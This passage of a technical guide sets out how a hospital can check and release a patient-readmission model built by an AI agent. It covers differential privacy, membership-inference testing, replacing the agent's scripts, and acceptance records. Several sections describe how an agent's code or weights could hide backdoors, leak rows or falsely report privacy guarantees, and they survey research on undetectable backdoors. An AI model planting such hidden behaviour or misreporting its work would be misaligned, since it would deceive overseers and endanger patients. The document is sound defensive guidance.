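With ε (epsilon) = 1 and δ (delta) = 0, any result is at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely with the patient as without. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient is in the table, which means odds of 1 to 1. The released model can raise these odds to at most 2.72 to 1, a belief of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The same calculation gives the limits for other values:

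| ε, with δ = 0 | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks may achieve much less, but a hospital that advertises "differential privacy" with ε = 8 formally guarantees its patients very little.

A positive δ allows a small exception to the limit. δ has to be far below one divided by the number of patients, because a procedure that published the full row of one random patient out of 5,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/5,000.

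Differential privacy does not hide general patterns. If the model shows that patients over 80 with heart failure often return, it reveals something about all such patients, including those who were never in the table. The limit also applies to each row separately. If a patient had three rows, ε for that patient would be up to three times as large, so staff should check that each patient has only one.

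#### Why the agent's own code is not enough

The differential privacy guarantee comes from the training procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished model. For a neural network, the usual procedure caps how much each patient can change the weights in a training step, adds up the changes, and adds noise in proportion to the cap. If the agent's code caps the average change instead of each patient's, the script will still run and the model may predict well, but the stated ε will be wrong.

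Mistakes outside the training step can also reveal data. A preprocessor fitted without noise can reveal the highest age exactly. A program generates its noise from a number called the random seed, and if the agent knows the seed and writes it in the report, a recipient may be able to reproduce the noise. Malicious code can also print "ε = 1" even if the training did not meet that guarantee. Staff should therefore use an established library, review how the script calls it, and choose a secret random seed themselves.

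#### Why repeated selection spends privacy

Each use of the same patients' data adds to the total privacy loss. If each of the 18 or so passes in an Agentomics run had ε = 1 and the agent saw all the results, simple addition would give ε = 18. The upper limit on an attacker's belief would then be practically 100%. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but only under conditions that an agent with free access to the data does not meet.

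The agent's ordinary workflow has no finite differential privacy ε, because the agent reads rows and exact validation scores, then chooses columns and settings based on them. Adding noise in the final training step does not cover those choices.

A hospital that wants a differential privacy guarantee can have the agent write its script on invented or public data, as it would with a remote model, and then run the reviewed script once on the real table. The privacy loss then comes from a single known run. If the hospital releases an updated model a year later, it has to add the new model's ε to the first model's for every patient in both tables. A second release also carries a risk without differential privacy, because someone who has both models can compare them to learn about the patients added in between.

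### How secure research environments release a model

Hospitals can adapt the release procedure used by trusted research environments (TREs). TREs let approved researchers analyse confidential data on secure computers, and their staff check everything that leaves. In 2022, the UK project GRAIMATTER published recommendations for extending these checks to machine-learning models. A later project, SACRO, added more attack tests to GRAIMATTER's software and built a viewer that shows staff each requested file beside its risk report.

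For the readmission model, the procedure could go as follows:

1. **Before the run, set some patients aside.** Staff keep, say, 1,000 of the 5,000 patients out of the agent's container. Attack tests need people whom the model has never seen, and the agent's validation patients are unsuitable because they influenced its choice of model.
2. **Name the files to export.** The list might contain the ONNX file, one short preprocessing script and a one-page summary. Staff copy these files individually into a new folder and never export the agent's whole output folder.
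3. **Inspect the model's type and size.** They reject nearest-neighbour models and SVMs that store rows. The model file should normally be far smaller than the training data, and staff should ask for an explanation if it isn't. Some harmless neural networks and forests will exceed 0.6 megabytes, but then the hospital should consider a smaller model.
4. **Check the performance.** A much worse result on the set-aside patients than on the training patients suggests overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues call a gap of more than 10 percentage points clear overfitting, so a smaller gap is no proof of safety.
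5. **Run the attack tests.** Staff choose the acceptable results beforehand, including a true positive rate at a low false positive rate.
6. **Have a person decide.** Someone who did not build the model reads the results and approves the named files, asks for changes or refuses the release.
7. **Discard the workspace.** Staff delete the agent's container, output folder and temporary copies. If the hospital needs a record for an audit, it keeps one under the same protection as the patient table.

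#### A first membership test

The following lines provide a simple check before the more demanding tests. `risk` is the exported model's predicted probability, and `returned` is 1 for patients who came back:

```python
import numpy as np

def fit(risk, returned):      # probability given to the actual outcome
    return np.where(returned == 1, risk, 1 - risk)

limit = np.quantile(fit(risk_aside, returned_aside), 0.99)
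found = (fit(risk_train, returned_train) > limit).mean()
print(f"training patients above the limit: {found:.1%}")
```

The limit is set so that only 1% of the set-aside patients exceed it. If the model behaves the same on both groups, about 1% of the training patients will exceed it too. If 5% did, that would be a clear warning of a leak. A result near 1% is weaker evidence that there is no leak, since LiRA might still find one.

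The size of the table limits what the hospital can measure. With 1,000 patients set aside, a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to ten people, which gives a rough estimate, while a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single person. Setting more patients aside makes the test more precise but leaves fewer for training.

#### SACRO-ML

SACRO-ML offers checks before and after training. Its SafeModel component warns about risky settings, such as scikit-learn's default minimum of one patient per leaf, and detects when someone changes a setting without retraining the model. Staff define the acceptable settings in a file that researchers cannot edit. At the hospital, staff should run the final check outside the agent's container, because the agent could alter any software it installs.

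The attack part includes LiRA, the attribute test and a worst-case membership test, which learns from the model's outputs for the real training and test patients. An outside attacker would not normally know which patients are in which group, so the result should overstate the risk. Smith and colleagues want a worst-case test because nobody can control which new attacks people will try after a release.

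Some of the tests need only saved predictions, so the hospital can test the exported ONNX file itself without loading the agent's original pickle.

The software has changed since the original paper. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*, version 1.2.3 removed support for TensorFlow Privacy, including the safe version of Keras models, so users can't rely on the paper's description of automatic differential privacy for neural networks. AI-SDC's *SACRO-ML* (2026) lists new accuracy measures added to one of the attacks in January. PyPI (2026), Python's public package index, has version 2.0.1, with a publishing record dated 25 September. Results from different versions may not be comparable, so staff should note the version in their report.

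SACRO has a separate tool, ACRO, for tables and plots. ACRO marks each automated test as passed, failed or in need of review, according to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022). It can flag a count of 1 in a table in the agent's report, but staff still have to read the surrounding text.

#### Use in 2026

The Eastern England Secure Data Environment includes SACRO-ML in its procedure for exporting models (*Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP*, 2026). Researchers document the model's purpose and training and supply the required files. Output checkers then use the test results to decide whether to release the model, ask for a revision or refuse. Clarke and colleagues describe a trial of the software there in which the checks fitted into real projects without disrupting the analysis, although users needed clearer guidance.

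*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider framework of 28 statements. Each statement is assigned to a responsible role and ranked as something people must, should or could do. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be. A hospital with one model can use the tiers to avoid spending weeks on a minor risk.

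### What the protection costs

Most of the basic measures reduce accuracy only slightly. Naming the files, removing the notes and refusing models that store rows take some planning but leave plenty of good models to choose from. A minimum leaf size may even improve predictions for new patients, because it reduces overfitting.

Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy more. The noise has to hide one patient's contribution, and one patient in 5,000 has much more influence than one in 5 million, so a small hospital loses more accuracy for the same ε. In a medical model, lost accuracy can mean that more patients miss follow-up care they need. Jebreel and colleagues warn that relying on membership inference as the measure of risk can lead to unnecessary losses of accuracy.

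Checking also takes a lot of staff time. Smith, Albashir and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, call manual checking of results a major bottleneck in research on confidential data. HIC Services, a secure environment in Dundee whose staff attack each model before release, says in its guide *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE* that models take longer to check than ordinary tables. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking models very much a specialist activity. A hospital without such a specialist would do better to ask an existing TRE for help than to let the agent interpret its own test results.

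The first hospital could run the model as a service instead of releasing it, and limit the number of queries. This would stop the second hospital from inspecting the weights, but the second hospital would have to send its patients' data to the first for every prediction, which is a privacy problem if the two want to keep their data apart.

I would release the readmission model without differential privacy if it is small, passes the attack tests and goes only to the second hospital, under a contract that forbids passing it on or trying to identify patients. The tests still matter because the contract cannot prevent theft. The case for differential privacy is much stronger for a public release, or for a table where just being included reveals something like an HIV diagnosis. If differential privacy makes the model too inaccurate to help patients, the hospital should keep the model in-house.

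## Accepting the model and its scripts for use

Along with the model file, the agent's output folder contains an inference script, a training script and a list of packages. Even if the model file is safe, any of these three can run code on the computer of whoever uses it.

Agentomics checks only whether the scripts work. According to Martinek and colleagues, it uses ordinary code to confirm that the inference script has the right name, accepts the right parameters and returns a correctly formatted prediction for every case in a different subset of the data. A script that also copied every patient's row to a hidden file would pass these checks.

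### Replacing, reviewing or isolating the script

The safest option is to discard the agent's inference script. An ONNX file already contains the calculation, so staff can open it with a short program of their own, a fixed loader, and use the same program for later models:

```python
import hashlib, pathlib
import onnxruntime, pandas as pd

APPROVED = "..."                     # the approved model's SHA-256 hash
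COLUMNS = ["age", "heart_failure", "creatinine"]    # order used in training

data = pathlib.Path("readmission.onnx").read_bytes()
if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != APPROVED:
    raise SystemExit("not the approved model")
model = onnxruntime.InferenceSession(data, providers=["CPUExecutionProvider"])

table = pd.read_csv("new_patients.csv")[COLUMNS].to_numpy("float32")
risk = model.run(["probabilities"], {"patients": table})[0][:, 1]
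if not ((risk >= 0) & (risk <= 1)).all():
    raise SystemExit("a prediction is not a probability")
```

The program hashes and opens the same in-memory copy of the file, so nobody can swap the file between the two steps. A fixed loader also makes the later tests more meaningful, because an agent's script could calculate predictions by a rule that isn't in the model file, and staff would then not be testing the model they release.

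Any preprocessing that does not fit in the ONNX file can stay as code that staff review by hand, provided it is short, because a reviewer will probably start skimming a 2,000-line script.

The remaining option is to always run the script in a container without network access. Each batch of patients gets a new container, which returns a plain text file with one probability per patient. Staff then delete the container so that the script cannot accumulate data across batches. The second hospital has to maintain this arrangement for as long as it uses the model. Isolation also does not prevent wrong predictions.

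The isolation also has to restrict what the code can do, and it has to be in place whenever the code runs. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a software library for training and evaluating agents. AgentTune tests generated code in a separate process with a time limit and fewer built-in Python functions. The researchers warn that this is not a security boundary, because nothing restricts which files the process can access. AgentTune can also run an agent's tools in separate processes, but if that fails, it runs them in the main process unless the user has turned on a stricter setting. The hospital's program should instead stop if the container does not start.

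For the readmission model, a fixed loader and perhaps one short reviewed function should be enough. Isolation makes sense for a valuable model that staff cannot simplify, and as an extra precaution for reviewed code.

### What static checks catch and miss

A static check examines a script without running it. It can quickly find network calls, shell commands and pickle loading, which an honest agent may have included out of habit. But a search for known dangerous names, like a pickle scanner, can miss calls, especially if the script puts their names together while running. For a short preprocessing function, an allowlist is practical:

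```python
# /srv/checks/script.py
import ast, builtins, pathlib, sys

modules = {"numpy", "pandas"}
functions = {"len", "range", "float"}              # Python's own functions
attributes = {"where", "clip", "fillna", "str", "split", "get_dummies"}

problems = []
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(pathlib.Path(sys.argv[1]).read_text())):
    extra = set()
    if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
        extra = {item.name for item in node.names} - modules
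    elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
        extra = {f"from {node.module}"}            # plain imports only
    elif isinstance(node, ast.Attribute):
        extra = {node.attr} - attributes
    elif isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        if hasattr(builtins, node.id) or node.id.startswith("__"):
            extra = {node.id} - functions
    problems += [f"line {node.lineno}: {name}" for name in extra]
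sys.exit("\n".join(problems) or 0)
```

Staff should think about each name before adding it to the list. The pandas method `apply`, for example, looks harmless but can call other methods by name, so adding it would weaken the list.

No static check can show whether the script is correct. A function that uses only approved names can still fill in a missing value from the wrong column, or lower the predicted risk for patients with one specific laboratory value. The reviewer should therefore ask for a reason for every constant and condition.

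Scripts need this review even when their results are correct. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) had language models write programs that analyse electricity grids. Among programs whose answers matched the reference number, engineers confirmed that 66% did the requested analysis when the model had only received error messages and tried again, and 88% when it had received selected documentation and more targeted repairs. Agentomics also sends back error messages until a script passes. The hospital compares predictions for many patients instead of a single number, so a wrong script is less likely to match by luck, but it could still be wrong for cases outside the comparison.

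### Rebuilding the environment

The conda environment lists everything the agent installed, including packages from failed experiments. The second hospital needs only the packages that the loader and the preprocessing function use, perhaps NumPy, pandas and ONNX Runtime, and their dependencies. Staff should write this list themselves and look up any unfamiliar name, since a misspelled name can belong to a stranger's package.

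```bash
# First hospital, on the connected machine
pip download --only-binary :all: --dest wheels --requirement needed.txt
pip hash wheels/*.whl            # staff copy versions and hashes to locked.txt

# Second hospital
pip install --no-index --find-links wheels --only-binary :all: \
  --require-hashes --requirement locked.txt
```

`--require-hashes` makes pip reject any package without a matching hash, including dependencies. `--only-binary :all:` excludes packages that pip would have to build from source, which can run the package author's code during installation. Both machines need the same version of Python and the same type of operating system. The easiest way to ensure this is to use one container image with a fixed hash.

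A version number alone is a weaker check than a hash, since a package server could supply a different file under the same number. As with the language model's weights, a matching hash does not show that the developers are trustworthy.

### Hidden behaviour in the model

Even if the scripts and packages are under control, the model itself can contain a backdoor. The model might predict readmission well for ordinary patients but return a very low risk whenever a record contains a certain combination of values. The backdoor is stored as ordinary numbers, so an ONNX, safetensors or XGBoost file can contain it and still be valid.

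IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI for several years to find ways to detect such backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes much more computation.

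Methods developed for one kind of model often failed on another, and the programme concentrated on images, language and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A hospital whose data is a table of patient records therefore can't assume that an existing detector will work. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. If a detector flags the readmission model, the cause may be an ordinary flaw rather than an attack, but staff should still correct it.

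Boosted trees offer a simpler check than neural networks. XGBoost creates each leaf from training patients, so at least one of them should reach every leaf. A leaf that none of them reaches needs an explanation:

```python
import xgboost

model = xgboost.Booster(model_file="readmission.json")
reached = model.predict(xgboost.DMatrix(train), pred_leaf=True).astype(int)
seen = {(tree, leaf) for row in reached for tree, leaf in enumerate(row)}
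nodes = model.trees_to_dataframe()
leaves = nodes[nodes.Feature == "Leaf"]
print(set(zip(leaves.Tree, leaves.Node)) - seen)    # leaves without patients
```

Here `train` contains the training patients after preprocessing. A leaf may be empty for an innocent reason, for example because the agent added artificial patients to balance the two outcomes. An attacker could spread a hidden rule over many leaves that real patients reach, so finding no empty leaves does not show that the model is safe.

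### What 3,000 good predictions show

A readmission model is often wrong about individual patients, so staff need to define failure as something that should almost never happen. They could train a simple model themselves and count a failure when its prediction for a patient differs from the agent's model's by more than 30 percentage points and a clinician can find no reason for the difference.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases, this chance falls to 5% when

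p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If staff see no failures in 3,000 cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so the 1,000 patients the hospital set aside would give a limit of 0.3% if there were no failures. A single failure among 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A small test cannot rule out a high failure rate. In a demonstration of AgentTune, Lyngkhoi and colleagues used an automatic gate to decide whether to deploy a retrained model. The model got all six held-out cases right, up from two before retraining. By the same calculation, six correct answers out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

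The agent's validation patients are unsuitable for deciding whether to accept the model, as they were for the attack tests. Agentomics' validation score usually tracks performance on hidden test data closely, but in the 15% of runs with the weakest results, the median correlation between the two was only 0.59, compared with 0.97 in the other runs. Martinek and colleagues recommend hiding the test data from the agent and calculating the scores with fixed code.

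The 0.1% limit also applies only to similar patients. The second hospital may treat older people or record diagnoses differently, so it should test the model on its own past patients before relying on it.

The calculation offers no protection against a deliberate trigger. Suppose the trigger is one combination of values in four columns, each with 100 possible values. There are 100 million combinations, and 3,000 patients can cover at most 0.003% of them. Someone who knows the combination can enter it in a record instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

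### The theoretical limit

More testing cannot solve this in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan-approval model. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the trainer can tell customers which tiny change to their application will get it approved.

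One of their results applies to any model, as long as secure digital signatures exist. A tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs cannot find, in a feasible amount of computing time, even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

The paper also covers testers who can read all the weights and the training data, but only for two training methods that use random features, one for networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer must control the random numbers used in training, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the researchers did not test this result on any real architecture.

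The proofs rule out a universal test that could clear any model from an untrusted source. They don't show that a backdoor in the readmission model would be undetectable. The hospital has the model file, so it can do more than submit inputs, and the results about visible weights don't cover boosted trees.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the limit to networks with many layers. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell its backdoored models from honest ones. The result holds only if the network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, its later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs are whole numbers within a set range. The backdoor also does less than the one in the bank example. Its owner can find very different inputs that the model treats as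 nearly the same, but cannot choose any output they like. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors is weak, because people without the secret key can get better results than its owner.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion for defenders when attackers can only influence the labels of training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender can use the same procedure to learn it too. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Experiments on four language models supported this result. But the result offers the hospital little help, because staff have no examples of the trigger before an attack. The proof also does not cover trainers who control the weights or the random numbers, and the hospital's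 agent controls both.

### Retraining the model without the agent

The hospital can regain that control by training the final model itself. It has the data and enough computing power, and Agentomics provides a separate retraining command, `train.sh`, which Martinek and colleagues describe on the project's website. Staff review the training script, then run it in a new container without the language model or network access, using their own package list and random seed. They release the resulting model and discard the one the agent trained.

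Retraining the model from its scripts in an empty container removes anything the agent wrote directly into the weights. It also reveals missing files. Agentomics' passes share a file system, so a script may depend on a model from an earlier pass, in which case it will fail in the empty container.

Staff can run the agent's training script with five different seeds and compare the resulting models' scores with that of the agent's model. If the agent's model scores far above all five, the agent probably did not make it with that script alone, and staff should find out why the scores differ before releasing anything.

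Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, but they warn that the problem is much harder when the customer relies on the trainer's expertise as well as its computers. An agent supplies that expertise, since it chooses the type of model and writes the script. Retraining will reproduce any hidden rule in the script or in a package, so the review has to come before retraining.

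A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that queries the model on random inputs and combines the answers so that a few bad ones have little effect. The guarantee holds only if the true pattern in the data is simple, for example close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree. If the hospital knew that readmissions followed such a pattern, it could train a simple model on its 5,000 rows in seconds and would not need the agent's model.

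The effort spent checking a model should also depend on who would gain from a backdoor. A loan applicant has a reason to manipulate a score, while few people would gain from changing a readmission prediction. A backdoor can also do much less harm if the prediction only adds patients to a follow-up list and never removes anyone a doctor has put on it.

### Signatures and provenance

After accepting the files, the first hospital has to get them to the second without anyone changing them. A digital signature combines a file's hash with a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Staff can sign one list of hashes for the whole release:

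```bash
# First hospital, on a machine that the agent has never used
sha256sum readmission.onnx prepare.py load.py locked.txt record.txt > SHA256SUMS
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f /media/key/release -n readmission SHA256SUMS

# Second hospital
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f signers -I release@first-hospital.example \
  -n readmission -s SHA256SUMS.sig < SHA256SUMS \
  && sha256sum --check --strict SHA256SUMS
```

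The second hospital should confirm the public key by telephone, because someone who can replace the files in transit may also be able to replace a key sent with them. It should use only the files on the list, and it should check the version in the record because an old model with a known fault still has a valid signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the hospital's key signed these exact files, but the files, like a signed pickle, could still be harmful.

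A provenance record shows how the model was made by listing the hashes of the container image, the language model, the packages and the scripts, along with the random seed and the names of the people who ran and checked the job. If a package later turns out to be malicious, staff can use the record to find every model trained with it. The record is only as reliable as whoever writes it, so a program on the host, not the agent, should collect the hashes. Agentomics exports a complete trace of the agent's actions and code. This trace can help an investigator, but it should stay at the first hospital because it may contain patient data.

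Good test results cannot replace this record. AgentTune can turn an agent's past failures into training examples, retrain the model and put the new version into use if it passes an automatic gate. Lyngkhoi and colleagues warn that the gate is "an accuracy check rather than a provenance check". If an attacker has influenced both the training examples and the test cases, the new model can score better because of the attack and so pass the gate. AgentTune does not require a person to approve the model before it goes into use, though the operator can add that step.

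The hospital would face the same risk if it retrained its model every year on new records and accepted any version with a better score. It should keep a test set of earlier patients' records that new data cannot alter, and repeat the full acceptance procedure for each version.

### The acceptance record

The record for the readmission model could look like this:

| Check | Who performs it | Evidence | Cause for rejection |
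|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and isolation | The engineer who ran the job | Hashes of the image, language model and packages, and the result of the network test | A hash that differs, or a missing or failed network test |
| Scripts | A programmer who did not run the job | The reviewed scripts, the output of the static check, and a reason for each constant and condition | An unapproved name, an unexplained line, or a script too long to review |
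| Packages | The engineer | `locked.txt` and the installation log | A package without a hash, or one that nobody can explain |
| Retraining | The engineer, using the reviewed script | The random seeds, the training log and the scores of all the models | A script that fails in a new container, or an unexplained gap between the scores |
| Format and predictions | The engineer, with programs the agent cannot change | The validation output and the largest difference in any patient's prediction | A file in another format, or an unexplained difference |
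| Behaviour | A statistician and a clinician | The number of test patients, every failure, and any leaves without patients | More failures than the limit set beforehand, or a suspicious rule |
| Disclosure | An output checker | The results of the attack tests and the list of files for release | A result above the limit, or patient data in a file |
| Release | A manager who did not build the model | The signed list of hashes | Any missing or failed check |
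| Receipt | The second hospital | The signature check and results for its own past patients | An invalid signature, or poor local results |

One person can fill several of these roles in a small hospital, but whoever ran the agent should not also review the scripts or approve the release. Evidence that contains patient data stays at the first hospital, and the second hospital receives a summary.

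An unfinished check should count as a rejection. AgentTune's optional human review, for example, denies a request if nobody answers in time. Approval covers only the files whose hashes are in the record, so a new package version or a one-line change to the preprocessing needs a new entry and signature.
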